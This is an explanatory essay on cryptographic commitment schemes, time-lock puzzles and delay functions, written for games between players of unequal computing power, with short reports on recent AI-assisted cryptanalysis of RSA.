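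These records came mainly from faster computation. Eisele (2026) writes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Anthropic's Claude model to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Neither record broke a 2,048-bit key, the size in common use. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site, extrapolates that factoring a 2,048-bit number with the same method would be about 35 billion times harder. At Weis's rate, that would take about a trillion GPU-years.

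In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to attack old 1,024-bit RSA keys with fewer resources than before, one for forging signatures and the other for factoring a key (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) made a more serious announcement in a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing unreleased models and, independently of the other, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the algorithms that internet security relies on. These flaws had been there all along. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different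 mathematics.

The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing power the attacks need or exactly what they break. In their joint statement, the companies did not say whether RSA is affected. The weaknesses are unrelated to an attack Anthropic had published days earlier on lattice cryptography, a family of post-quantum methods. Rakt (2026) reports in *Claude n'a pas cassé le chiffrement RSA-2048* that the lattice attack has no practical effect on systems in use.

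The events of December show that a safety margin measured in years of searching protects a player who relies on a generator only against the attacks the player knows about. Adding 20 bits to a seed offsets a millionfold increase in speed, but it may do little against an opponent who has found a method that avoids the search. The player may not find out, since an opponent with such a method has every reason to keep it secret. The two companies disclosed theirs, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

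A new algorithm threatens only the schemes whose security depends on the problem it solves. If someone found a fast way to factor, a generator that relies on factoring would lose its security guarantee, but the player could switch to one based on another function. A secure generator exists as long as some one-way function does, though the player still has to pick a function that is actually one-way. Some commitments also rely on a particular problem being hard, and solving it could expose the hidden value or let the sender change it, depending on the scheme.

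### Measuring strength by memory

Game theorists have also compared players by how much they can remember. In these models, each player uses an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move helps determine the next state. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), Elchanan Ben-Porath studied very long zero-sum games in which each player picks an automaton at random before play begins. He found that a larger automaton gives a player almost no advantage unless it is exponentially larger than the opponent's.

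Suppose a player in matching pennies flips 20 coins and builds a 20-state automaton that repeats the results in order. An opponent with unlimited memory would watch the first 20 rounds and win every round after that. An opponent that is itself an automaton can do this only if it ends those 20 rounds in a different state for each pattern it might have seen, and 20 coin flips can produce more than a million patterns. It therefore needs more than a million states to reliably predict the 20-state machine, and more than a trillion to predict a 40-state machine built the same way.

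This follows the same pattern as the seed search, with memory in place of time. In both cases, the amount of time or memory the player needs grows in proportion to the length of its secret, while the amount the opponent needs doubles with every added bit.

Gilad Bavly and Abraham Neyman studied games with players of three different strengths in *Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality* (2014). They showed that even when everyone sees every move, strong players can coordinate the moves of weak players during a game in a pattern that an opponent of intermediate strength can't detect. They proved this for automata of different sizes and for players who remember different numbers of past rounds.

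Coordination of this kind can help a team. In the dice game described earlier, teammates win more often if they share a random source. Bavly and Neyman's result suggests that a team with one strong member may not need a private shared source, because its weaker members can follow signals in public play that the opponent cannot decode.

### Games that limited players cannot settle

In matching pennies, polynomial-time players can reach an approximate equilibrium because extra computing time hardly helps either of them once both use good pseudorandom generators. Other games have no such equilibrium.

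One reason is that randomizing may lower a player's payoff. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2010) take rock-paper-scissors and deduct 1 from a player's payoff for using a deterministic program and 2 for using one that randomizes. Against any strategy, some single action does at least as well as a random mix before these deductions, and its deduction is smaller. So neither player would randomize in an equilibrium, and because rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium without randomizing, this version has none. Halpern and Pass show that when randomizing carries no extra deduction, an equilibrium always exists in finite games of this type, provided that the payoffs and the distribution of the players' private information are computable.

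Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, get a similar result by limiting computation instead of lowering players' payoffs for using it. Two players with the same fixed number of steps play one round of matching pennies, then use their remaining steps to print as many characters as they can. Whoever prints more wins a bonus of 1. Drawing a random bit takes at least one step, which leaves fewer for printing. A player who randomizes could therefore do better by building the best fixed reply into its program and using the saved step to print another character. But if either player stops randomizing, the other can exploit its fixed choice in matching pennies.

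Their main example is a zero-sum game with no fixed limit on the number of steps. Both players receive the same list of puzzles, each an output of a one-way function, and try to find an input that produces each output. Each puzzle is longer than the last by the same amount, so the first takes about n guesses to solve by brute force, the second about n², the third about n³, and so on. The player who solves more puzzles wins.

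With n = 1,000, there are ten puzzles, with secret inputs of 10, 20, 30, and so on up to 100 bits. At a trillion guesses per second, a player can try every input to the 40-bit puzzle in about a second. The 50-bit puzzle takes 19 minutes, the 60-bit puzzle 13 days, and the 70-bit puzzle 37 years. A rival who allows enough extra time can solve one more puzzle than the player, whatever time limit the player sets for its program.

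Halpern and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist that take exponential time to invert, this game has no equilibrium between polynomial-time players, not even an approximate one. Any polynomial-time program can solve only a limited number of the puzzles, except with small probability. Another program with a larger polynomial running time can solve more, so each player always has a reason to switch to one that runs longer. If the players had unlimited computing power, the game would have an equilibrium in which both solve every puzzle and tie.

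The outcome depends on the length of the puzzles. If the game had a single puzzle with an n-bit input, neither player could solve it in polynomial time with more than negligible probability, so both could settle for a random guess. Halpern and colleagues compare the version with many puzzles to Bitcoin mining, in which people compete to solve cryptographic puzzles for a reward and keep buying more powerful machines to do so.

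## Which kind of cryptographic commitment protects the weaker player?

A weaker player who commits to a move needs a statistically hiding scheme, because a stronger opponent may be able to break hiding that relies on a hard computation. If the stronger player commits instead, the weaker player needs a statistically binding scheme. No ordinary two-party scheme is both, so the right choice depends on who commits.

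Every commitment scheme has a commit phase and an open phase. In the commit phase, the sender combines its value with a random string and sends the result to the receiver, who in some schemes sends messages too. In the open phase, the sender reveals the value and the random string. The receiver repeats the computation and accepts the value only if the result matches what the sender sent earlier. A sender breaks the binding if it can produce two openings that the receiver would accept, one for heads and one for tails.

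### Why no ordinary scheme has both properties

Suppose the sender has committed to heads. The receiver holds a record of the messages from the commit phase, and there are two possibilities:

- No random string would have led to the same messages for tails. An unlimited receiver can try every string for both values and learn that the value is heads.
- Some random string would have led to the same messages for tails. An unlimited sender can find that string and open the commitment as tails. The receiver has to accept, because an honest sender who had chosen tails might have sent exactly these messages.

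Allowing imperfect hiding does little to stop an unlimited sender from changing the committed value. If an unlimited receiver can guess the value correctly 55% of the time, the sender can still switch from heads to tails at least 90% of the time. In general, if the receiver's best guess is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, the sender can switch with probability at least 1 − δ. The receiver can always recognize a commitment that fits only heads, so at most a share δ of commitments to heads can be of this kind, and the sender can switch all the others.

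If P = NP, a player could cheat with an ordinary computer. The receiver can check an opening quickly, so finding one is a search problem that such a computer could then solve. Every ordinary commitment scheme therefore relies on some problem being hard for at least one of the players.

### Matching the scheme to the players

With unequal players, only one of the two properties has to withstand the stronger one.

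| | Hiding must withstand | Binding must withstand | Suitable scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker player commits | The stronger player | The weaker player | Statistically hiding, computationally binding |
| Stronger player commits | The weaker player | The stronger player | Computationally hiding, statistically binding |

Halevi (1997), in *Theory and Practice of Secret Commitment*, gives the same advice and adds that following it can make a scheme more efficient. The underlying problem only has to be hard for the weaker player, so the keys can be shorter.

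Binding and hiding also differ in how long they have to last. Naor, Ostrovsky and colleagues (1998), in *Perfect Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP Using Any One-Way Permutation*, note that a cheating sender has to solve the hard problem during the interaction, which may last ten seconds or ten minutes. The receiver can keep working on the messages for as long as it likes. A computationally hiding scheme may still be enough if the choice only has to stay secret for a few minutes.

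In matching pennies by mail, only one player has to commit. The weaker player can commit and wait for a plain-text reply, or it can ask the stronger player to commit first. In the second case, the weaker player sends its choice in plain text only after its opponent is bound, so it doesn't need a scheme to hide that choice, but the opponent might refuse to open the commitment after losing.

### Committing with a hash function

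A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that have the same digest. A player who sends the digest of "heads" can't later claim to have written "tails". But like any commitment made without randomness, this one hides nothing, because the receiver can hash both words and compare.

The usual remedy is to hash the move together with a random string, called a salt. Searching for a 128-bit salt takes at least as long as searching for a 128-bit seed, so the scheme is safe against opponents with limited computing power who know no better attack than search.

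A hash commitment to one of two moves with a 128-bit salt is not safe against an opponent with unlimited computing power. There are 2¹²⁹ combinations of move and salt, and a 256-bit hash function has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests. If the digests are spread out as if at random, the chance that some salt for the other move gives the same digest is about 1 in 2¹²⁸. An opponent who tries every combination will therefore almost certainly find only one match and learn the move.

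The same scheme doesn't reliably bind an unlimited sender either. Instead of picking a salt at random, a cheat could search all 2²⁵⁶ pairs of a salt for heads and a salt for tails before committing. On average, one pair shares a digest, and a cheat who finds such a pair can open the commitment both ways. A longer digest would fix the binding, and a longer salt would fix the hiding. With a 512-bit salt, each digest would match about 2²⁵⁶ salts for heads and almost exactly as many for tails.

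This last step assumes that the hash function does more than make collisions hard to find. Halevi and Micali warn in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* that a function with only that property could still leak part of its input. It could also map more salts for heads than for tails to a particular digest, and a receiver with unlimited computing power could then count both and bet on the side with more.

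They describe a scheme that avoids these problems. To commit to one bit with a 256-bit hash function, the sender does the following:

1. It draws a random string of 1,030 bits and a random set of positions in that string.
2. It checks whether the string has an odd or even number of 1s in those positions, and flips its secret bit if the number is odd.
3. It sends the digest of the string, the set of positions and the resulting bit.

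The sender opens the commitment by revealing the string. To change the secret bit, it would need a different string with the same digest. The digest has only 256 bits, so the string still has at least 774 bits of entropy on average to anyone who has seen the digest. That makes the count almost exactly as likely to be odd as even. Halevi and Micali prove that changing the secret bit changes the probabilities of the possible commitment messages by less than 2⁻²⁵⁶ in total.

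The player spends about 2,060 truly random bits to hide one.

### Pedersen's scheme

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, describes a scheme that hides a value perfectly. It uses arithmetic modulo a large prime p, in which only the remainder after division by p counts. The players agree on two numbers g and h that both have order q, for some large prime q. This means that each has exactly q different powers modulo p. To commit to a value s, the sender draws a random r between 0 and q − 1 and sends

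c = gˢhʳ mod p.

To open the commitment, it reveals s and r.

A toy version uses p = 23, g = 4 and h = 9, where g and h both have order 11. Tails is 0 and heads is 1. A player who commits to heads with r = 3 computes 4 × 9³ = 2,916, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. A player who commits to tails with r = 10 also gets 18. The table lists every possible commitment.

| r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
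|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 1 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 18 |
| Heads | 4 | 13 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Both rows contain the same eleven numbers, once each. Because r is random, every number is equally likely whichever move the player chose. An opponent who receives 18 can work out that the player chose either heads with r = 3 or tails with r = 10, but cannot determine which, even with unlimited computing power.

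The binding depends on the discrete logarithm of h, which is the power to which g has to be raised to give h. Here it is 8, because 4⁸ leaves a remainder of 9. A sender who knows this number can open any of its commitments both ways. Conversely, Pedersen proves that two openings of one commitment, (s, r) and (s′, r′), reveal the logarithm:

log_g h = (s − s′)/(r′ − r) mod q.

In the example, this is 1/7 modulo 11, which equals 8 because 7 × 8 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. So a sender who can't find the logarithm can't change its move. Anyone can find it in a minute with numbers this small, but no published method is practical on ordinary computers for primes of 2,048 bits or more.

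The sender must not know the logarithm, but the receiver may, since the table looks the same to someone who knows that the logarithm is 8. Pedersen has a trusted center choose g and h, or lets the participants choose them with a coin-flipping protocol, so that nobody knows the logarithm. When the receiver is stronger than the sender, the receiver can choose h itself. The sender then has to check that h is not 1 and that h raised to the power q gives 1. If the sender accepted h = 1, its commitment would be 1 for tails and 4 for heads, and the receiver could read the move.

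In some schemes the sender can't make such a check. *Efficient Commitment Schemes with Bounded Sender and Unbounded Receiver* (Halevi, 1999) discusses one based on factoring, in which the sender draws a random x and sends x⁴ modulo N for one value and 4x⁴ modulo N for the other. The scheme is safe if N is the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. If the receiver chose N = 5, the first value would always give 1 and the second always 4. A sender would notice such a small N, but there is no known way to check a large one without its factors. Halevi therefore has the sender square the result one more time for each bit of N, which hides the value whatever N the receiver picks. For N = 5, which has three bits, the three extra squarings turn both 1 and 4 into 1.

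A large quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms quickly, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. A sender with such a computer could open a Pedersen commitment to a different value, but a receiver with one still couldn't read the sender's commitments, even those it had kept for years. A secret mathematical shortcut of the kind found in 2026 would have the same effect. One reason Halevi and Micali give for preferring schemes like Pedersen's is that the sender stays protected even if the problem behind the scheme turns out to be easy.

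### When the stronger player commits

Pedersen's scheme is unsafe to accept from a stronger player, who may be able to find the logarithm. Moni Naor designed a scheme for this case that uses a pseudorandom generator, which might stretch a 128-bit seed into 384 bits. The receiver first sends a random 384-bit string R. The sender then picks a seed and runs the generator on it. To commit to tails, the sender sends the output unchanged, and to commit to heads, it first flips the output's bits wherever R has a 1. It opens the commitment by revealing the seed.

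To open a commitment both ways, the sender would need two seeds whose outputs differ in exactly the positions where R has a 1. There are 2²⁵⁶ pairs of seeds and 2³⁸⁴ possible strings R, so at most one R in 2¹²⁸ allows this. The weaker player picks R, so it doesn't have to trust the opponent's choices or assume anything about the opponent's computing power.

The hiding is only computational. It lasts as long as the receiver can't tell the generator's output from random bits.

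### How little the weaker player has to assume

Pedersen's scheme relies on discrete logarithms, and Halevi and Micali's relies on collision-free hashing. Cryptographers have also looked for statistically hiding schemes that work with any one-way function. The function only has to be hard for the weaker player to invert, since the stronger player gains nothing by inverting it.

The first results were for players with extremely unequal power. *Fair Games Against an All-Powerful Adversary* shows that a weak player and an all-powerful player can carry out oblivious transfer using any one-way function. In oblivious transfer, one player has two messages and the other receives one of them, without the first player learning which.

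Oblivious transfer is enough to make a commitment. The sender splits its secret bit into a pair of bits that are equal for tails and different for heads, and repeats this 128 times with new random pairs. The receiver learns one bit of each pair by oblivious transfer, which tells it nothing about the secret. To open the commitment as the other value, the sender would have to change one bit in every pair, and each time it has an even chance of changing the one the receiver knows. Its chance of avoiding detection in all 128 pairs is 1 in 2¹²⁸.

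Ostrovsky, Venkatesan and Yung (1992), in *Secure commitment against a powerful adversary*, studied commitments between a weak player and a powerful one, with either as the sender. According to Naor and colleagues, they showed that any one-way function lets a weak sender commit to a powerful receiver. However, the receiver needed exponential time to follow the protocol, so a player could use this scheme only against an opponent who really had such power, not as a precaution against one who might.

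Naor and colleagues removed this requirement for one-way permutations. Their scheme uses interactive hashing, in which the receiver asks questions that narrow down a secret string to two candidates:

1. The sender picks a random x and computes y = f(x), where f is the one-way permutation. It keeps both secret.
2. The receiver picks some positions in y and asks whether y has an odd or even number of 1s there. It asks n − 1 such questions, one at a time, about an n-bit string.
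3. Each answer rules out half of the remaining strings, so exactly two are left at the end. The players count the larger one as heads and the smaller one as tails.
4. The sender announces "same" if y stands for its chosen move and "opposite" if it doesn't.

For example, let y be the three-bit string 101. The receiver asks for the parity of the first two bits and then of the last two, and both answers are "odd". Only 101 and 010 fit these answers. A player who wants to commit to heads announces "same", since 101 is the larger string. The receiver can't tell which of the two strings is y, so the announcement doesn't reveal the player's choice.

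The sender opens the commitment by revealing x. To cheat, it would need one input that f maps to 101 and another that f maps to 010. A sender that saw all the questions in advance might be able to search for two inputs whose outputs gave the same answers. Because the questions come one at a time, the sender can control at most one of the two final strings and would have to invert f to find an input for the other.

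The scheme takes a lot of communication. With 256-bit strings, the receiver asks 255 questions, and the players exchange about 65,000 bits to commit to a single bit. The scheme also needs a one-way permutation. An ordinary one-way function can map many inputs to one string and few to another, so the receiver could guess that y was the string with more inputs.

Haitner and colleagues solved this problem in 2007 by proving that any one-way function is enough. Commitments cannot exist without one-way functions, so no weaker assumption would be enough. Their construction starts with a scheme in which the sender commits to two values, one after the other, and is bound to at least one of them. A cheating sender could wait to hear which value the receiver wanted to use, then cheat on that one. To prevent this, the construction makes the sender send a hash of its first value before hearing the choice,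 which fixes in advance which value it can cheat on.

The many rounds are unavoidable for schemes this general. *Finding Collisions in Interactive Protocols* (Haitner, Hoch and colleagues, 2021) proves tight lower bounds on the number of rounds for statistically hiding schemes made from one-way permutations. The bounds apply to "black-box" constructions, which run the permutation without using any details of how it works. *On the round complexity of black-box constructions of commitments* (Xiao, 2012) states the result as a minimum number of rounds that grows in proportion to n/log n. By contrast, two rounds are enough for a statistically binding scheme made from any one-way function.

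A weaker player who wants to assume as little as possible can therefore do better by letting the stronger player commit. If the weaker player has to commit, it can avoid the extra rounds by relying on a more specific assumption. Once the players agree on the parameters, both Pedersen's scheme and Halevi and Micali's need only one message to commit.

Statistical hiding has another advantage in a long game, where a player might commit to a hundred moves at the start and open them one by one. Naor and colleagues note that with a perfectly hiding scheme, opening some commitments reveals nothing about the unopened moves beyond what can be inferred from the opened ones. They report that attempts to prove the same for computationally hiding schemes had failed, and Xiao wrote in 2012 that it was still unknown whether this holds for standard computationally hiding schemes.

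### Protecting both players with outside help or physics

In *Unconditionally Secure Commitment and Oblivious Transfer Schemes Using Private Channels*, Rivest asks how players could make commitments if P equaled NP. He proposes using a trusted helper, Ted, who can leave before the sender chooses a value.

Ted picks a random line y = ax + b, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime p. He gives a and b to Alice, the sender, and one random point on the line to Bob. Alice commits to a value x₀ by sending Bob only y₀ = ax₀ + b. She opens the commitment by revealing x₀, a and b, and Bob checks that both (x₀, y₀) and his point lie on the line. To change her value, Alice would have to reveal a different line that still passes through Bob's point, which she doesn't know. Two different lines cross at most once, so she succeeds with probability at most 1/p.

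The hiding is very nearly perfect, though Rivest describes it as perfect. If the x-coordinate of Bob's point is one of the two numbers that stand for heads and tails, he can tell which one Alice chose. With a 128-bit prime, the chance of this is about 1 in 2¹²⁷.

Quantum mechanics cannot take the place of a trusted helper against a cheat with unlimited technology. *A brief review on the impossibility of quantum bit commitment* recounts that a quantum protocol appeared in 1993 with a proof of its security, but the proof was wrong. Mayers, in *Unconditionally secure quantum bit commitment is impossible*, shows that every quantum bit commitment protocol fails against such a cheat, and Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau independently found a similar result in March 1996.

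The reason is similar to the one for ordinary messages. If the particles Bob receives are the same for heads and tails, Alice can keep other particles entangled with them and delay the measurements the protocol requires. She can then change heads to tails by acting only on the particles she kept. *The quantum bit commitment theorem* calls the proof "remarkably simple". *Defeating classical bit commitments with a quantum computer* shows that adding unconditionally hiding classical commitments, such as Pedersen's, doesn't make the quantum protocols secure.

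In 1988, researchers proposed a solution in which Alice uses two computers that can't communicate, one to commit and the other to open. If the computers are far enough apart, the speed of light prevents them from exchanging messages in time. A simple version resembles Naor's scheme. The two computers share a random string w in advance, and Bob sends a random string R to the first. To commit to tails, the first computer replies with w. To commit to heads, it flips the bits of w wherever R has a 1 and sends the result. Later, the second computer announces w. To change the committed value, the second computer would have to know R, which Bob sent only to the first.

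Bob can enforce the separation by keeping the computers far apart. If they are 3,000 kilometers apart, a signal needs at least 10 milliseconds to travel between them, so the second computer can't learn R before then. *How suspicious parties can work together safely* (2019), a news release from Leiden University, explains that Adrian Kent extended the idea from 1999 onward by having the two sides keep exchanging messages at precise times. Max Fillinger proved that a 2015 scheme of this kind stays secure almost indefinitely, or until the devices run out of memory. Researchers had thought it stayed secure for only a few milliseconds.

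*The quantum bit commitment theorem* argues that Kent's scheme is compatible with Mayers's claim that the impossibility theorem covers protocols that use special relativity. Its reason is that the scheme requires both players to have verifiably separate sites and to exchange messages on a schedule. A weaker player can therefore protect itself with Kent's scheme only if it can run equipment in two places and the opponent cooperates.

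Noise can also protect both players. Suppose Alice sends 1,000 random bits over a line that flips each one with 10% probability. Bob isn't sure what she sent, and she doesn't know which bits arrived wrong. If she later reports her bits honestly, about 100 will differ from what Bob received. If she lies about 200 of them, about 260 will differ, and Bob will notice. Bob might miss a lie about a few bits, so the players allow only strings that differ from each other in many places.

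This works only if neither player can secretly remove the noise. *On the (Im)possibility of Basing Oblivious Transfer and Bit Commitment* (Damgård, 1998) analyzes "unfair" channels, on which honest players know only that the noise lies within some range, while a cheater knows the exact level. Commitment is possible if the maximum noise level is below a threshold that depends on the minimum, and impossible if it is above that threshold. An opponent with better equipment might widen the range, so a weaker player shouldn't rely on noise it can't measure or control.

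The last approach assumes limited memory instead of limited computing power. Someone broadcasts a stream of random bits that is too long for anyone to store, and the player keeps the bits at a few random positions. An opponent who stored half of the stream will be missing about half of the player's bits, and later computation cannot recover them. Researchers have used interactive hashing in this setting for oblivious transfer, from which the players can make a commitment as before. The memory limit only has to hold during the broadcast, so the method suits a player whose opponent has far more processors but not far more storage.

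## Is it enough to keep the secret until the opponent has moved?

A player in matching pennies only has to hide its move until the opponent has replied. A commitment that the opponent can eventually decipher is therefore good enough if deciphering it takes longer than the time allowed for a reply. It can even be better than one that hides the move forever, such as a Pedersen commitment, because the opponent can still compute the move if the player refuses to open the commitment.

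### Secrets that the receiver can break

In *Weakly Secret Bit Commitment*, Syverson (1998) proposed commitments that bind the sender as firmly as ordinary ones but that the receiver can break with a predictable amount of time or computation. Recovering the hidden value is only "moderately hard". The work required has a minimum, which protects the sender until the deadline, and a maximum, which protects the receiver by ensuring they can recover the value without the sender's help.

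One use is a sale between strangers. The vendor encrypts investment advice with a strong key and sends it along with a weak commitment to the key. The customer pays, and the vendor sends the key. A customer who doesn't pay can still break the commitment, but the advice will be out of date by the time they do. If the vendor takes the money and disappears, the customer can get the advice late in the same way. If the advice is junk, the vendor's signed message is evidence of the fraud.

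Two people can also swap goods this way. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an item that loses its value over three days. Alice sends hers under a lock that takes Bob four days to break, and Bob sends his under a lock that takes Alice a day. They then take turns resending the same items under easier locks, which take four hours, forty minutes and one minute to break, until Bob sends his key openly. At each step, a player who stops gets the other's item later than if they continued. Syverson notes that the players can adjust the locks if one has a faster processor.

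Syverson also describes a lottery whose result depends only on the numbers of the tickets sold. An organizer who could calculate the result quickly might add tickets until one of them won. Syverson makes the calculation last until well after sales close, so the organizer has to publish the final list before anyone can know the winner.

The obvious way to make such a lock is to encrypt the move with a short key and let the receiver search for the key. This works badly for a weaker player, because an opponent with a thousand computers can search a thousand times faster than with one. The opponent might also find the key early by luck.

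### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, replaced the search with a calculation that has to happen one step at a time. To lock a move, the sender does the following:

1. It picks two large secret primes, p and q, and multiplies them to get n.
2. It chooses the number of squarings t = TS, where T is the delay in seconds and S is the number of squarings per second that the solver can do.
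3. It encrypts the move with a random key K, picks a number a, and publishes the encrypted move, n, a, t and K + a^(2ᵗ) mod n.

The solver starts with a and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. Subtracting the result from the last published number gives K. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers finish hardly any sooner than one.

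The sender has a shortcut because it knows p and q. It divides 2ᵗ by (p − 1)(q − 1) and uses the remainder as the exponent. In a toy puzzle with n = 77, a = 2 and t = 10, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so it divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4 and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. The sequence soon repeats with numbers this small, but a solver can't rely on this when the primes are large and random.

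Suppose the weaker player can do a million squarings per second, and the opponent is 100 times faster and has 60 seconds to reply. The opponent can do 6 × 10⁹ squarings in that time, so the puzzle must require more than that. Solving it by squaring would take the weaker player more than 100 minutes. With the shortcut and a 2,048-bit n, the weaker player needs only a few thousand multiplications, which take a few milliseconds.

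The puzzle has only one key as its solution, so the sender can't change its move. The sender later reveals p and q so the opponent can check the move with the same shortcut the sender used. If the sender refuses, the opponent still learns the move by finishing the squarings shortly after the deadline.

The lock also works only if the opponent has no shortcut of its own. Anyone who can factor n can open it at once. Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to spread the squarings over many machines to any large degree, but did not prove that none exists.

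### Misjudging the opponent's speed

The player has to estimate how fast the opponent can square numbers, and a wrong estimate can make the lock useless. The table shows how long the opponent takes to solve two puzzles, one 10% longer than the example's minimum and the other ten times as long as that minimum.

| Opponent's speed relative to the player | 6.6 × 10⁹ squarings | 6 × 10¹⁰ squarings |
|---|---|---|
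| 100 times | 66 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 150 times | 44 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 6.6 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 2,000 times | 3.3 seconds | 30 seconds |

An opponent who is 150 times faster instead of 100 solves the first lock with 16 seconds to spare and wins every round. A larger safety margin adds almost no work for the sender, because doubling the number of squarings adds only about one step to the sender's shortcut. But the receiver has to wait longer if the sender refuses to open the commitment.

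Even experts get these estimates wrong. In 1999, Ron Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years. Rivest explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he started from 3,000 squarings per second and assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. Those assumptions imply about 50,000 squarings per second in 2016. Bernard Fabrot, who started around then, averaged almost 800,000 squarings per second and finished in April 2019. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that he used a processor found in ordinary PCs. A second team used a programmable chip and took only two months, averaging about 15 million squarings per second, more than 200 times the rate the forecast implied for 2019.

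A player who needs to keep a secret for a minute rather than decades only has to estimate the opponent's current hardware. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) puts faster processors at 2 to 8 times the speed of an ordinary computer for the sequential work of opening a time lock, and a hypothetical custom chip at about 28 times. For puzzles that a machine solves by trying many hashes at once, the advantage is between a thousand and ten million times. An opponent with much more hardware may therefore open a time lock only modestly faster. But the figure of 28 is an assumption calibrated on a published chip design, and Maleki and colleagues stress that it isn't an upper limit.

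*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) calls existing time-lock puzzles "step-lock" puzzles, because they fix the number of steps but not how long each one takes. It proposes tying the delay to the response time of a particular chip, whose tiny manufacturing differences make it hard to copy. The opponent would need that chip to solve the puzzle, so a faster computer would not help, but somebody would have to deliver the chip.

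### Delay functions

Unlike a time-lock puzzle, whose creator knows the answer from the start, a verifiable delay function doesn't need anyone to know the answer in advance. It takes a set number of sequential steps to compute, and whoever computes it can produce a short proof that others can check quickly. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026) found that on an Apple M4 computer, checking took about 12 milliseconds over most of the range of delays, while computing time grew with the number of steps.

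Two players can use such a function to toss a coin. Each sends a random number within 60 seconds, and the function turns the two numbers into heads or tails. If even the faster player needs more than 60 seconds to compute the function, whoever sends last can't choose a number that produces the result they want. Neither player has to open a commitment afterward, and either can finish the calculation alone.

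The faster player still learns the result first. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, calculate the head start as T(1 − 1/δ), where T is the time the slower player takes to compute the function and δ is how many times as fast the faster one is. If the slower player takes 100 minutes and the faster one takes 1 minute, the head start is 99 minutes.

Shang and Chen argue that many proposed delays of a few seconds are too short because attacks on them are profitable. In one of their examples, the attacker rents hardware that is three times as fast for 5 cents per second and gains $10 by learning the result early. With a 5-second delay, the attack costs about 8 cents. The delay would have to be 10 minutes to make the attack unprofitable. With cheaper hardware and a gain of $50, the required delay rises to about three days, far too long for a blockchain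 that adds a block every 12 seconds.

The calculation assumes the attacker profits whenever it finishes before the honest players. In the coin toss, learning the result early is no use if neither player can act on it after the 60 seconds are up, so the delay only has to last longer than 60 seconds on the fastest hardware. The longer delays matter when the result also affects something else, such as a market that stays open.

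### Refusing to open

In Manuel Blum's coin toss for the car, Alice learns the result before Bob does, because she opens her commitment only after he has replied. If she has lost, she can hang up and claim the line failed. If they then agree to let Bob toss a coin alone, she wins three times out of four, half the time in the first toss and a quarter of the time in the second. If they start over instead, she can keep hanging up until she wins.

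More elaborate protocols can reduce this advantage but not remove it. Richard Cleve proved that no two-party coin toss can prevent a noticeable bias, even if the cheater has limited computing power and can do nothing worse than quit early. He considered the fallback result each player would use if the other quit. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so they match about half the time. At the end they always match, so some message must make them noticeably more likely to match. Just before that message, one player is better informed than the other and can quit when its own fallback is unfavorable, leaving the other with an older one.

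Time locks avoid this limit by adding an assumption about how fast a player can solve a puzzle. In Cleve's argument, the cheat has time to solve any puzzle that the honest player could solve, and can then decide whether to quit. If the deadline is too short for this, the cheat must decide before learning the solution.

Blum originally required only that a cheating player be unable to bias the toss in its own favor. The player could still bias it against itself, so this requirement is weaker than the one Cleve ruled out. The players can meet it by agreeing that whoever quits loses. Chung, Guo and colleagues note in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (2018) that two players then need only a one-way function.

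This rule is harder to apply in larger groups, because a player may quit on purpose to help a partner on the other side. Chung and colleagues prove that if at least two players want heads and at least two want tails, no protocol can protect a single honest player against everyone else acting together. A simple protocol does prevent deviations that would benefit every member of a coalition. Two players, one from each side, toss a coin by Blum's method, and everybody accepts the result.

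There also has to be a penalty for refusing to open a commitment. On a blockchain, a program can hold a deposit from each player and give it to the other player if the depositor doesn't open their commitment in time. In matching pennies with a stake of $100, a deposit of more than $100 makes refusing worse than losing. But an opponent who can block messages could stop an honest player from opening in time and then collect the deposit.

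Deposits work less well when nobody knows in advance how much a refusal could be worth. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that penalties fall short when rare payoffs are extremely large, and cites a $20 million loss that someone caused by exploiting such an imbalance.

### Bots that trade first

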